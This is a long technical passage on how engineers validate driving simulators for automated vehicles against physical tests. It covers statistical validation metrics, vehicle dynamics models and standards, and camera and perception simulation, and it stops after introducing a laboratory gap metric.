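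The double validation metric was designed to correct this. *Enhancing Radar Model Validation Methodology for Virtual Validation of Automated Driving Functions* (Elster, 2025) uses it to report two numbers. The first is the bias, which is the signed difference between the averages, here 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.20 metres. (Elster subtracts in the opposite order and would write −0.20.) The second is the difference in shape, which is the area recalculated after shifting all the simulated results by the bias, here 0.16 metres.

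The two numbers suggest different repairs to the simulator. A constant delay in the simulated brakes might explain a bias, whereas a difference in shape suggests that the simulator varies too much, too little or in the wrong way. In the example it varies too little, but you would have to look at the runs to learn that, because the figure of 0.16 metres doesn't show it.

For safety, the most important fact in the table is that the simulator never reproduces the closest real stops. Three of the five real runs ended nearer to the target than any simulated run. Even after shifting the simulated results by the bias, the closest one is 1.2 metres from the target, 20 centimetres farther than the closest real stop. The area metric gives these extremes little weight. If one real run in a hundred ended a metre closer than its simulated counterpart and the others matched perfectly, the area would be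 only 1 centimetre.

Simulated and real distributions can also match when the simulator assigns results to the wrong conditions. Ferson and colleagues give the example of a weather model that predicts summer temperatures in winter and winter temperatures in summer. Its daily forecasts are very inaccurate, even though their distribution over the year is exactly right. Similarly, a simulator that confused wet and dry roads could have an area metric of zero over a mixed set of tests. Testers can avoid this by calculating the metric separately for each condition.

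Finally, a distribution shows only the share of results at each value, so comparing two distributions does not reveal a difference in the number of results. Wikman and Nilsen (2025), in *Statistical Evaluation of Radar Simulation Models Towards Real Data*, therefore counted radar detections separately when they applied the double validation metric at Volvo Cars. They found that the simulated radar tended to produce more detections than the real one. Elster compares two radar data sets only if their sizes differ by less than 10%.

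### Images and other large data sets

A camera image consists of millions of numbers, so nobody can draw one cumulative curve for a set of images. For the Fréchet inception distance (FID), researchers pass every image through a neural network trained to recognise everyday objects and take about two thousand numbers, called features, from one of its last layers. They then calculate the average feature vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together, for the real and the simulated set:

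FID = ‖μₓ − μ_y‖² + Tr( Σₓ + Σ_y − 2(ΣₓΣ_y)^½ )

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For the stopping gaps above, this is 0.20² + (0.38 − 0.16)², or about 0.09 m². FID thus adds something like the bias and the difference in spread into a single number, and ignores any other difference in shape.

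Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids that restriction. It relies on a function k, the kernel, which is near 1 for two very similar items and near 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two real items, and y and y′ are two simulated ones. If the simulator is perfect, a real item resembles a simulated one as much as it resembles another real one, and the terms cancel. With a suitable kernel and enough data, MMD can detect any difference between the distributions.

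Both measures depend on choices that the area metric does not require. FID relies on a network that may respond strongly to the colour of the sky and hardly at all to a distant pedestrian a few pixels high. With MMD, a very broad kernel makes all images look alike, and a very narrow one makes every image look unique. Neither result has a physical unit, and both vary with the number of images. A useful reference is the same measure computed between two sets of real recordings, for example from different days. A simulator that passes this comparison may still cause the driving software to brake at the wrong time, because the measures compare whole collections of images and not individual situations.

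### Agreement between verdicts

For many purposes, what matters is whether a physical and a simulated test lead to the same verdict. Engineers can count the four possible outcomes in a two-by-two table. Suppose they run 100 paired tests with these results:

| | Physical pass | Physical failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated pass** | 88 | 6 (false confidence) |
| **Simulated failure** | 2 (false alarms) | 4 |

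The simulated and physical verdicts agree in 92 of the 100 tests, only two more than if the simulator had passed every car. The simulator missed six of the ten physical failures, and two of the six simulated failures were false alarms. Because failures are rare in most test sets, these two shares are much more informative than overall agreement.

These shares are often very uncertain. With six misses in ten failures, the 95% confidence interval for the share of missed failures is 26% to 88%. The shares also depend on which scenarios the testers chose. Adding a hundred easy tests that every car passes would raise the agreement to 96% without improving the simulator.

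The result of a physical test may itself vary between runs. If a car passes a given test 80% of the time, two physical runs will disagree 32% of the time, so even a perfect simulator would be expected to agree with a single run only 68% of the time. In such scenarios, it makes more sense to compare pass rates over repeated runs.

A pass/fail verdict also doesn't show how far a result was from the pass/fail limit. A stop one centimetre from the target counts the same as a stop three metres from it, so a simulator may match every real verdict in an easy test set and still be too inaccurate near the limit.

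### Variation and lack of knowledge

The differences in all these comparisons have two kinds of causes, which need different treatment. Aleatory uncertainty is the real variation between runs, which remains however many tests are done. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing a value exactly, such as the grip of the track on the day of the test, and better measurements can reduce it.

Variation appears in the comparison as the spread of a cumulative curve. A fixed but unknown value shifts the whole curve by an unknown amount, so engineers should run the simulation for a range of possible values and keep a separate curve for each. In Elster's example, a reference sensor places an object 10 metres away with an uncertainty of 2 centimetres, so the simulation has to cover distances from 9.98 to 10.02 metres. The outermost curves form a probability box, and the area metric then measures only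 the area between the box and the real curve.

Suppose the testers in the braking example know the grip only roughly, which could move every simulated stop by up to 0.15 metres in either direction. The closest simulated stop could then be anywhere from 1.25 to 1.55 metres, and its distance from the closest real stop counts as 0.25 metres instead of 0.4. Over all five ranks, the area metric falls from 0.28 to 0.13 metres. If the uncertainty were 0.4 metres, the metric would be zero.

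In both cases, the testers know less about what the simulator predicts, so the measurements are less able to contradict its predictions, even though the simulator has not improved. Ferson and colleagues accept this consequence because a prediction can be accurate without being precise, and they treat precision as a separate part of its value. Anyone who reports the area should therefore also report the width of the box, since a careless survey of the track can improve the score by widening the box.

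Elster found further cases in which probability boxes give misleading results. For example, when one box is much wider than the other, both parts of the double validation metric can be zero even though the distributions inside the boxes differ. The remedy is to compare each real curve with each simulated curve and report the range of biases and shape differences.

Treating the unknown grip as variation, and drawing a new value for every simulated run, would also be wrong. The track had only one grip that day, so the spread of the real stops must have had another cause. Drawing new values would widen the simulated distribution, perhaps until it matched that spread, but the match would be accidental.

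Having only a few runs is another form of lack of knowledge. Even if the real and simulated stops came from the same bell curve, with the spread of the five real stops, two samples of five would have an average area metric of about 0.25 metres, so the measured 0.28 metres is weak evidence of any fault. For simple cases, the US National Academies suggest working out a confidence interval for the difference between model and measurement, or testing whether the difference exceeds a tolerance. The 95% interval for the bias of 0.20 metres runs from about −0.3 to 0.7 metres, so five runs are too few to tell whether the simulator is slightly pessimistic or badly optimistic.

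If engineers accept a simulator whenever a statistical test shows no significant difference between real and simulated results, the simulator is more likely to pass with fewer runs, because few differences are significant in a small sample. It is safer to require that the whole confidence interval for the difference lie within the tolerance, because testers then need enough runs to show agreement.

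### From the decision to a tolerance

How large an error is acceptable depends on the decision the simulation supports. Suppose a car passes if it stops at least 0.5 metres from the target. The tolerance is the distance between the simulated result and that limit, and it applies only to errors where the real car stops closer to the target than the simulated one. If the simulated car stops at 3 metres, the pass remains correct even with an error of 2.5 metres, but if it stops at 0.6 metres, an error of 11 centimetres is too much.

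To set one tolerance for a whole set of scenarios, developers have to choose the smallest margin they are willing to rely on. With a tolerance of half a metre, they can use simulated passes at 1.0 metre or more and must test the closer ones on a track. The tolerance has to cover variation as well as bias. In the example with five stops, the bias is 20 centimetres, but the closest real stop is 40 centimetres closer than the closest simulated one.

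Engineers can then work backwards from the half-metre allowance to limits for the individual models. At 50 km/h, a brake response that is 36 milliseconds too early in the simulator uses up the allowance, and so does a deceleration about 0.4 m/s² too high. If both faults are possible, the allowance has to be split between them. At 80 km/h, 22 milliseconds or 0.16 m/s² uses it up. A fixed limit on the deceleration error would therefore be needlessly strict at the lower speed or too loose at the higher one.

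The spread between repeated physical tests sets a lower bound on the tolerance, so Elster derives requirements for radar models from repeated real measurements. When he recorded the same scene on two days and rebuilt the equipment in between, the median bias was 0.3 decibels, so a stricter requirement would be meaningless for that set-up. The spread limits what testers can check but doesn't determine what is safe. If the decision calls for a tolerance of 10 centimetres and repeated track tests differ by 40, the testers need a better-controlled experiment or a scenario with more margin, because relaxing the tolerance would not solve the problem.

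In *Evaluation Methodology for Physical Radar Perception Sensor Models Based on On-Road Measurements*, Magosi, Wellershaus and colleagues (2022) found no accepted method for objectively quantifying the quality of sensor models, and Elster still saw no consensus on metrics two years later. More research may produce better measures, but it is unlikely to produce one for every purpose, because the purposes conflict. Engineers who look for defects early in development can tolerate false alarms if the simulator misses few real failures. An authority that accepts simulated passes as evidence most needs to know about tests that pass in simulation but would fail in reality. In its white paper *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025), the industry association prostep ivip accordingly distinguishes four levels of credibility, from showing trends to verifying and validating a product virtually.

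The simulator with the five stops has an area metric of 0.28 metres. It could be adequate for comparing two versions of the braking software, since a bias that affects both equally disappears from the difference between them. With the same area metric, it would be unfit to support the claim that the car always stops at least 1.25 metres from the target, because all five simulated stops satisfy the claim but two of the real ones do not.

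## Vehicle dynamics: braking, steering and tyres

A vehicle model computes how the car moves after the driving software issues a command. If the software requests full braking at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), braking starts after a delay, because the request has to travel through the car's network and the brake unit has to react. Pressure then builds in the brakes and makes the wheels turn more slowly than they would if they rolled freely. This difference, called slip, produces the braking force between tyre and road.

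A tyre's braking force grows with slip up to a peak and then drops as the wheel locks. *An Applied Review of Simulation Validation Approaches on a Vehicle Dynamics Model* describes a truck model that Salaani, Rao and colleagues (2021) built for the US road safety agency NHTSA. In this model, the front tyres' braking force peaks at 21% slip, at 0.81 times the load on the tyre. The model divides the total force by the vehicle's mass to get the deceleration, and adds this up over time to get speed and position.

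The stopping distance is approximately

d = v·t₀ + v·t_b/2 + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t₀ the dead time before anything happens, t_b the time the braking force takes to build up, and a the full deceleration. With a dead time of 0.1 seconds, a build-up of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 9 m/s², the three terms are 1.4, 1.4 and 10.7 metres, so the car stops in 13.5 metres. A simulator without the dead time would stop it in 12.1. If the target were exactly 12.1 metres away, the simulated car would just avoid it and the real one would hit it at 18 km/h.

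A braking delay increases stopping distance in proportion to speed, while weak brakes or poor grip increase it in proportion to the square of speed. If a simulation omits a delay of 0.1 seconds, its stopping distance from 50 km/h is 1.4 metres too short. If its deceleration is 10% too high, the distance is 1.0 metre too short. From 100 km/h, these errors grow to 2.8 and 3.9 metres. Comparing simulated and real stops from two speeds can therefore help to distinguish the two faults.

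### Single-track and multi-body models

Steering follows a similar chain. The front wheels turn after a delay, and because the car is still moving in its old direction, the tyres roll at a small angle to their path. This slip angle produces a sideways force. The single-track model, also known as the bicycle model, merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another. For small angles, the slip angles are

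α_f = δ − (v_y + l_f·r)/v_x  and  α_r = −(v_y − l_r·r)/v_x

and the car moves according to

m·(dv_y/dt + v_x·r) = F_f + F_r

I·dr/dt = l_f·F_f − l_r·F_r

Here δ is the steering angle of the front wheel, v_x and v_y are the forward and sideways speeds, and r is the yaw rate, which is how fast the car rotates about its vertical axis. The distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles are l_f and l_r, m is the mass, and I is the resistance to rotation. In the simplest version, each sideways force F is a constant times the slip angle. This works in gentle bends, but it puts no limit on the tyres' grip, so the simulated car can take corners at speeds that would make a real car skid.

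A multi-body model treats the body and each wheel as separate masses connected by the suspension, so it can compute load transfer. When a 1,500 kg car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase and a centre of gravity 0.55 metres above the road brakes at 9 m/s², about 280 kg of load moves from the rear wheels to the front. In a bend, load moves to the outer wheels. A tyre's grip grows less than proportionally with its load, so the outer tyres gain less grip than the inner ones lose. In Salaani's tyre data, the peak sideways force falls from 0.78 to 0.65 times the load when the load doubles.

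*Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such detail matters in closed loop. The team took the planned path from a lap of the Monza circuit on which their driverless race car had reached 267 km/h. They had the same control software follow that path while driving a multi-body model with 14 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). They then repeated the lap 30 times with each of seven altered versions and compared the car's largest sideways deviation from its path.

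The detailed model was off by about 0.1 metres on average. The single-track model and the versions with simplified tyres were off by 0.3 to 0.4 metres, or more than 40%. The version without load transfer was off by about 0.2 metres. Nearly all the versions strayed less from the path than the real car did, so they made the car's control look better than it was.

In a second experiment, the team changed the speed. No real laps existed at those speeds, so they compared the altered versions with the detailed model. Near the limit of grip, reducing the tyres' grip and stiffness by 10% changed the car's behaviour over 18 times as much as any simplification did. Sagmeister and colleagues conclude that correct tyre parameters matter more than modelling every effect in detail. Ignoring the actuators' delay mattered even at low accelerations, so a simulator needs to model that delay for ordinary driving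 too.

The comparison with the real lap favours the detailed model. The team had fitted that model to recorded data in closed loop, but derived the simplified versions from it without refitting them. A single-track model calibrated separately might have come closer on this lap, although it would probably have done worse on others. The comparison also uses only one real lap, so it can't show how much the real car's departure would have varied between laps.

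### Typical errors and how to expose them

A single manoeuvre rarely exposes every fault, because some errors matter only at low speed and others only near the limit of grip.

| Part of the chain | Usual error in the simulator | Manoeuvre that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Controller timing | Commands arrive more regularly than in the car | Weaving at increasing frequency, with a time stamp on every command and response |
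| Actuator dead time | Braking or steering starts too early | A sudden request on a straight road |
| Brake pressure build-up | Full force arrives too early | A hard stop from low speed |
| Brake friction | Temperature has no effect | A series of hard stops, starting with cold brakes |
| Tyre friction | Grip is too high or has no limit | Full braking and hard cornering, on dry and wet surfaces |
| Load transfer | The load on each tyre stays fixed | Braking in a turn |
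| Road slope | The road is flat | The same stop in both directions |

Brake temperature is hard to simulate accurately, even with a detailed model. *High-Fidelity Multi-Body Simulator for Autonomous Racing* (2026) includes the lower friction of cold brake discs. Its simulated front-left disc was much hotter than the real one during the first two braking events after a warm-up, and matched the measurements only once the brakes had reached their operating temperature. Road brakes depend less on temperature than racing brakes, but an emergency stop is often the first hard stop of a journey, so a match between simulation and measurement later in a series of stops is less useful.

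Braking is more complicated to model in electric cars because they also slow down by using the motor as a generator. *Longitudinal Dynamics Model Identification of an Electric Car* (2020) describes a car whose regenerative braking worked only above about 8 km/h. A model that kept this braking constant down to standstill would simulate the end of the stop incorrectly.

Engineers can account for slopes by keeping a flat-road vehicle model and adding the missing forces separately, as Sagmeister and colleagues did for Monza. *Beyond the Plane* (2026) develops such an addition for roads with slope and banking and compares it with measurements from the same type of race car.

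### A truck on the track and in the simulator

Salaani and colleagues compared their model with an 11.8-tonne truck. They used a hardware-in-the-loop set-up, connecting the simulated truck to a test bench with real compressed-air brakes. On the track, the real truck made six full stops from each of two speeds. They ran only one simulation for each speed because they expected hardly any variation between simulated runs.

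| | Track, 48.3 km/h (mean) | Simulator, 48.3 km/h | Track, 96.6 km/h (mean) | Simulator, 96.6 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance (m) | 15.84 | 15.69 | 74.10 | 73.29 |
| Build-up of deceleration (s) | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Full deceleration (m/s²) | 6.99 | 6.62 | 5.21 | 5.22 |

The stopping distances agree to about 1%, but at the lower speed the simulated brakes built up force too quickly and then braked too weakly. By the formula above, the first error shortens the stop by about 1.4 metres and the second lengthens it by 0.7 metres, so they partly cancel. The deceleration errors show the problem more clearly, since a band of ±2.09 m/s² was needed to contain 95% of them.

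Salaani and colleagues conclude that a model can predict stopping distance without reproducing the brakes' fastest changes. This is reasonable for complete stops, but if a truck hits something early in the manoeuvre, the errors have no time to cancel. If the braking force builds up steadily over the times in the table, the real truck would hit an obstacle 10 metres ahead at about 35 km/h and the simulated one at about 33 km/h.

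The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. The team had adjusted the brake model to bring its stops closer to the measured ones, so the match is partly due to calibration. At the higher speed, the real truck's stops became shorter in every run after the second, from 81.5 metres to 69.2, probably because its brakes or tyres were changing. With that much variation, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 5 metres either way, so a difference of 0.8 metres could easily be due to chance.

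To test steering, the team drove at 48 km/h and slowly turned the steering wheel further. The model matched the truck well up to a sideways acceleration of about 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²). Beyond that, the real truck spun inwards on right turns but not on left ones, while the simulated truck behaved the same in both directions. In this range, the tyre model was known to oversimplify how grip depends on load and to omit the delay between a change in slip and the resulting force.

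The team then drove both trucks into a bend with a radius of 45.7 metres at increasing speeds. The results were similar up to about 55 km/h. At around 63 km/h, the simulated truck left its lane, but the real one stayed in its lane even at 64 km/h. A human steered the real truck and a generic steering program steered the simulated one, so this apparent false alarm may not be due to the vehicle model.

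Some newer simulators have no explicit vehicle model. Instead, a neural network, often called a world model, generates the next video images from what it has learned. *VehDyn* (2026) tests whether such videos show plausible braking distances and body movements for a given vehicle, speed and road. Its reference values come from CarSim, a conventional vehicle simulator, so a perfect score would show agreement with CarSim, and users would still have to compare CarSim with a real car.

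### Finding the parameters

Engineers can weigh a car and look up its gear ratios, but measuring its resistance to rotation and its suspension behaviour requires expensive test benches. Estimating these values from driving data is cheaper. In *Vehicle Dynamics Parameter Estimation Methodology for Virtual Automated Driving Testing*, Drechsler, Poledna and colleagues measured the mass, the centre of gravity and the tyres' cornering stiffness directly. They then drove the car at 30 to 70 km/h, accelerating, braking, steering suddenly and making double lane changes.

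The recorded pedal and steering inputs were replayed through a model with 11 degrees of freedom. An optimisation program tried many sets of parameters and kept those with the smallest root-mean-square error. It first fitted the powertrain using forward speed, then the sideways behaviour using roll and yaw, and finally the remaining forward and backward behaviour using pitch.

The fitted model reproduced a double lane change satisfactorily, though its body pitched more sharply at some moments than the real vehicle's, and errors in the braking phase carried over into the sideways motion. Drechsler and colleagues leave it to future work to find one set of parameters that holds for different manoeuvres. Until then, the method is much better suited to replaying the manoeuvre used for fitting than to predicting a new one.

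Parameters are difficult to estimate partly because different ones can have the same effect, as with the brake model whose errors in delay and deceleration cancelled out at 50 km/h. Gentle driving also provides almost no information about the tyres' peak grip, because the tyres never reach it. Exciting one part of the car at a time helps. For *Identification of Lateral Dynamics of an Autonomous Car Vehicle* (2026), researchers sent artificial signals to the steering motor of an automated test car on straight sections of track. This method has the advantage of including the actuator that the driving software will use.

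Another way is to derive a simple model's parameters from a detailed one, as in *A Methodology for Parameter Estimation of Nonlinear Single Track Models* (2021). The simple model runs faster, but it inherits any errors in the detailed model's tyres or suspension.

Parameters that fit one car may not fit another. *Optimizing Vehicle Dynamics* (2026) points out that manufacturing tolerances make physical prototypes deviate from their nominal design, and that remeasuring every parameter for each vehicle would be costly and impractical. Tyre wear and payload add to these differences as vehicles are used. A safety claim about a whole fleet therefore needs a range of parameter values, even if one set fits the test car perfectly.

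### The stability-control precedent

Regulators accepted simulated handling tests long before automated driving. UN Regulation 140 covers electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding. It lets a manufacturer test one vehicle physically and then use simulation to show that other versions of the same type comply. The stability control rules were originally part of a UN brake regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules.

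In the main test, the sine with dwell, a machine turns the steering wheel one way and then the other, holds it there for half a second and straightens it. This test suits simulation well because the manoeuvre is fixed, the system under test is well defined and a physical test of a closely related car is available.

ISO has standardised several comparisons of this kind. Unlike the ISO/TS 18571 rating, which scores pairs of curves, these standards prescribe the manoeuvre as well:

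| Standard | Manoeuvre | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 19364 | Steady circle or slowly increasing steering | Steering, sideslip and roll angles against sideways acceleration |
| ISO 19365 | Sine with dwell | Tolerances from ±15% for the first peak in yaw rate to ±25% for the second |
| ISO 22140 | Sudden steering or a single sine wave, among others | Simulated and measured response to the steering |

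ISO (2021) limits ISO 22140 to validating simulation software for the same kind of steering test on versions of a car that engineers have already tested physically. In the draft of ISO 23985, which covers gentle weaving, ISO likewise warns that validation with one test is significant only for a correspondingly small part of a car's behaviour. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 11010-1 instead helps engineers choose a suitable type of vehicle model for each manoeuvre, including for automated driving.

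Passing these tests does not validate a model for emergency manoeuvres by an ADS. ISO 19364 does not cover braking, and Salaani and colleagues warn that a model that is accurate for braking and steering separately may still be wrong when the car does both at once. An ADS may have to brake while swerving around a pedestrian, and the tyres must then share their grip between braking and steering.

The standards also compare the wrong quantities for a collision test. Whether a car hits a pedestrian depends on its position, but engineers do not compare position in the test with slowly increasing steering, because small errors in acceleration accumulate. ISO 19364 allows a tolerance of 0.1 m/s² plus 6% in sideways acceleration, which is 0.4 m/s² at 5 m/s². Over a swerve lasting 1.5 seconds, a constant error of that size shifts the simulated car 45 centimetres sideways, enough to turn a near miss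 into a collision.

Finally, the handling tests start with a known movement of the steering wheel, whereas an ADS steers by sending an electronic request, so a model could pass the tests even if its delay between the request and the movement of the wheels is wrong. The tests also run in open loop, without the driving software. Validation for an ADS therefore has to include the actuators, hard braking combined with steering, and closed-loop runs with the real software.

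Stability-control rules may have to change for automated vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 140* lists 2025 draft amendments from the European Commission and others that would apply the regulation to vehicles with an ADS.

### Small-scale vehicles

Researchers who cannot afford a full-size car often use a model car with real sensors and motors. It can expose faults in software, communication and closed-loop control cheaply, and a crash does little harm. However, Lambertenghi and colleagues note that a physical test with a model car does not by itself show that the result transfers to a full-size one.

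One reason is that time scales differently from length. With the same tyre friction, a tenth-scale car has to drive at 50/√10, or about 16 km/h, to stop in a tenth of the distance a full-size car needs at 50 km/h. Everything then happens √10 times as fast, so a delay of 0.1 seconds in the small car's computer has the same effect as a delay of 0.32 seconds in the full-size car. At full scale, that adds 4.4 metres to the stopping distance, compared with 1.4 metres for a delay of 0.1 seconds.

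The forces do not scale in proportion to size either. A tenth-scale copy of a 1.5-tonne car would weigh about 1.5 kilograms, and its small, lightly loaded tyres would not reproduce how a real tyre's grip changes with load. *A low cost small reconfigurable autonomous vehicle for research, testing and teaching* (2020) suggests that a kinematic model, which describes motion without calculating forces, may be adequate for a simulated 1.47-kilogram vehicle because the vehicle reacts so quickly. But those forces determine whether a full-size car stops in time in an emergency. Small vehicles are therefore useful for finding faults in the driving software, but to validate a full-size car's brakes and tyres, engineers need measurements from the car itself or a vehicle-in-the-loop test that uses it.

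## Cameras and image-based perception

Driving software has to recognise a pedestrian before it can brake for one, and many systems do this from camera images. A simulated camera is good enough for testing this recognition if the perception network makes the same detections in simulated images as it would in real images of the same scene. Errors can enter at every step, from modelling the virtual street to producing the final image.

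### From the street to the image

The simulator starts with the shape of each object and a description of how its surface reflects light. Virtual streets tend to be cleaner and more uniform than real ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues compare a real camera recording with a similar simulation and mark visible differences in the general appearance of the image, the vehicle models, the road markings and the road users. Some differences matter only in certain conditions. For example, many real road markings contain small glass beads that reflect headlight light back towards the car, so a virtual marking that looks like plain white paint may be accurate by day but too dark at night.

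The simulator then computes how light reaches each surface. In a real street, light bounces between buildings, cars and the road, and simulators that have to run in real time only approximate this, so their shadows can be too dark or too even. Fog is harder still. A common model gives the brightness of an object at distance d as

I(d) = J·e^(−βd) + A·(1 − e^(−βd))

where J is its brightness without fog, A is the brightness of the fog itself, and β is the fog's density. Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility. If visibility is 20 metres, a pedestrian 10 metres away keeps 22% of their contrast.

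This formula assumes evenly lit fog, but at night, a car's headlights mostly light the fog directly ahead. *SynFog* (2024) presents synthetic images with three densities of fog, lit by the sky or by artificial lights. Networks trained on these images did better in real fog than networks trained on other data. The images are therefore useful for training, but they are suitable for testing only if a network fails about as often in the synthetic fog as in real fog of the same density.

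The lens determines where each point appears in the image. In the simplest model, an object of height H at distance Z is f·H/Z pixels high, where f is the focal length in pixels. For a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, f is about 1,660, so a 1.80-metre pedestrian 100 metres away is only 30 pixels high. If the virtual camera points 0.1° too high or too low, the whole image shifts by about 3 pixels. With the camera 1.2 metres above a flat road, software that estimates distance from where a pedestrian's feet touch the road could then place someone who is 50 metres away at 54 metres. Real lenses also bend straight lines, blur fine detail and produce flare around headlights, effects that a simple simulated camera does not reproduce.

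Camera images are noisy because light reaches the sensor at random. If a pixel collects 10,000 electrons on average, the count varies by about 100, or 1%, from image to image. In a dark area where a pixel collects 100 electrons, the count varies by about 10, or 10%. A simulated night image without this noise is cleaner than a real one. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. In 30 milliseconds, a pedestrian crossing 10 metres ahead at 5 km/h moves about 7 pixels across the image.

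Finally, the camera's software turns the measurements into a picture. Each pixel usually records only one colour, so the software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels (demosaicing) and then adjusts brightness and contrast. A graphics engine produces full-colour pixels directly and can skip these steps. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) simulated cameras with different pixel sizes, exposures and processing, and measured how each choice affected a network's precision in detecting cars. Such experiments help engineers decide which parts of a camera to model carefully, although the results depend on the network used.

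Engineers can check a camera model by photographing standard test charts instead of a whole street scene. In *Validating Camera Sensor Models for Virtual Testing of Vision Systems*, Ulreich, Funk Drechsler and colleagues (2026) used this method to test the default camera in the CARLA simulator. They examined its geometry (where points appear) separately from its radiometry (how bright they are), and fitted a better model to their real camera. The new model improved on the default by 113% in contrast and by 85% in the curve that relates scene brightness to pixel values. These percentages are relative to the default camera, so they do not show how much error remains.

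The team then had a neural network detect a Euro NCAP pedestrian dummy at distances from 5 to 100 metres. The network's detection confidence was higher on the default camera's images than on those from the improved model or the real camera. Simulating with the default camera therefore risks overestimating how early a car would recognise a pedestrian.

### Comparing images and comparing detections

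Engineers can compare real and simulated images directly, or run the same perception network on both and compare its outputs. Direct measures include the average difference between pixels and structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. Both measures need closely matched image pairs, because a shift of a few pixels counts as an error along every edge. For unpaired sets of images, researchers often use measures such as the Fréchet inception distance.

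*Virtual KITTI 2* (2020) pairs real street recordings from the KITTI dataset with virtual copies in which the camera follows the same path. The researchers ran a vehicle-tracking program on both versions. For every pair, they found settings that gave high and similar tracking accuracy on the real and the virtual video. This is weak evidence of equivalence, because someone testing a finished product cannot choose its settings to make the two results match.

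Images that look alike to a person may lead to different detections, because a network can respond to fine textures and edges that people barely notice. It may also ignore an obvious change in colour. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. They used ten image generators to make synthetic versions of 96 KITTI images, then ran three unchanged networks on the real and synthetic versions. One network predicts the steering angle, one marks the drivable area, and one marks lane lines.

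Of the ten generators, the one whose images most resembled their Virtual KITTI targets had an average structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.59. The drivable areas that one network marked in these images and in the real ones had an overlap of 0.38, where 1 is perfect. The researchers classed another generator as failed because its images were so poor, with an SSIM of 0.25, yet its drivable-area overlap was 0.58, the highest of the ten. For a second network, which predicted steering, the first generator's images gave results closer to those from real images. Choosing between these two generators by appearance would therefore have selected the better one for steering but the worse one for detecting drivable areas.

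A network can produce the same output for a real image and its synthetic copy for different reasons. It might steer correctly on a real road because of the lane markings and on the virtual copy because of the skyline, and the agreement would then be unlikely to carry over to other roads. To detect this, Safaei and colleagues altered each image as little as possible until the network's output changed by a set amount. The pixels that had to change most form a map of what the network relied on, and the maps for the real and synthetic images can be compared. *C-DFF* (2026) describes a version of the method that groups these pixels into concepts such as road or sky, and warns that badly matched image pairs exaggerate the difference.

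In 426 of 2,880 comparisons (14.8%), the images and outputs matched relatively well but the evidence the network used did not. This is barely more than the 13.5% expected if the two kinds of agreement were unrelated, so the count itself is not alarming. It does suggest, however, that matching outputs are almost no indication that the network used the same evidence.

Safaei and colleagues also tested the method on a case with a known answer by training a copy of the steering network to rely on an artificial patch in the corner of the image. The map concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the level expected by chance. But when they computed the differences with another common technique, the two sets of results agreed closely only for the drivable-area network. The method is therefore better for choosing suspicious cases to inspect than for scoring a simulator.

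### One scene on a proving ground and in simulation

In the open-loop study described earlier, Reway and colleagues compared an object detector's performance on proving-ground videos with its performance on videos from two simulators. A gap that appears with only one simulator is probably due to that simulator and not to the detector.

A companion experiment shows how large such gaps can be. In *Validity Analysis of Simulation-based Testing concerning Free-space Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Reway, Drechsler and colleagues tested a network that marks free space, the unoccupied area a car can safely drive into. In an indoor hall in Ingolstadt, Germany, they laid out a two-lane street with a dummy cyclist in front of the test car and a soft imitation of an oncoming car in the other lane. They set the lighting to 470 lux for day and 13 lux for night, and filled the hall with fog until visibility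 was 20 metres. The day setting was about as bright as an office, while an overcast noon outdoors is usually more than ten times as bright.

To build the virtual copy, the team placed a camera in the simulator CarMaker at the real camera's measured position and angles. They matched the road markings, chose similar-looking models for the cyclist and car, and used tall buildings to represent the hall's walls. They used CarMaker's ready-made day and night settings and its exponential fog model, which lacked the physical parameters needed to reproduce the fog in the hall.

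To score the network, they labelled the free space by hand in selected images and interpolated the labels for the images in between. They calculated the share of free pixels and the share of occupied pixels that the network classified correctly. The table gives the percentage difference between the real and simulated results.

| Share of pixels marked correctly | Day | Night | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
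| Free pixels | 5.9% | 8.6% | 335.0% |
| Occupied pixels | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.6% |

Reway and colleagues conclude that the simulation was valid by day and at night but not in fog. The conclusion about fog is clearly right, but the figure of 335% is odd. The network found no free space in some simulated images, so its score must have been lower in simulation than in reality, and a score cannot fall by more than 100%. The team probably divided the difference by the simulated score instead of the real one, which would make the simulated score about 77% lower than the real one. The agreement on occupied pixels in fog means very little, because a network that marks nearly everything as occupied gets almost all of these pixels right.

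The conclusion about night is more doubtful. In the example images, the network marked the real dummy cyclist as an obstacle but missed the virtual one. A cyclist seen from behind at 10 metres fills only about 1% of such an image, so missing one hardly changes a score averaged over all pixels, but it can determine the result of a test of whether the car stops. By day, the network also missed the virtual cyclist, though it found the bicycle, and it detected a nonexistent vehicle on the left kerb.

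### Real cameras in front of virtual scenes

Engineers can avoid modelling the camera by using a real one in the laboratory. With over-the-air stimulation, the camera films a high-resolution screen that shows the simulation. With direct data injection, a cable carries the simulated image to the car's computer, bypassing the lens and image sensor. Reway used both methods to repeat daytime, night-time and rainy proving-ground drives in the laboratory, and proposed a metric, G, for the gap. G combines established measures of perception performance into one number that is positive when perception does worse in the simulation than in reality.

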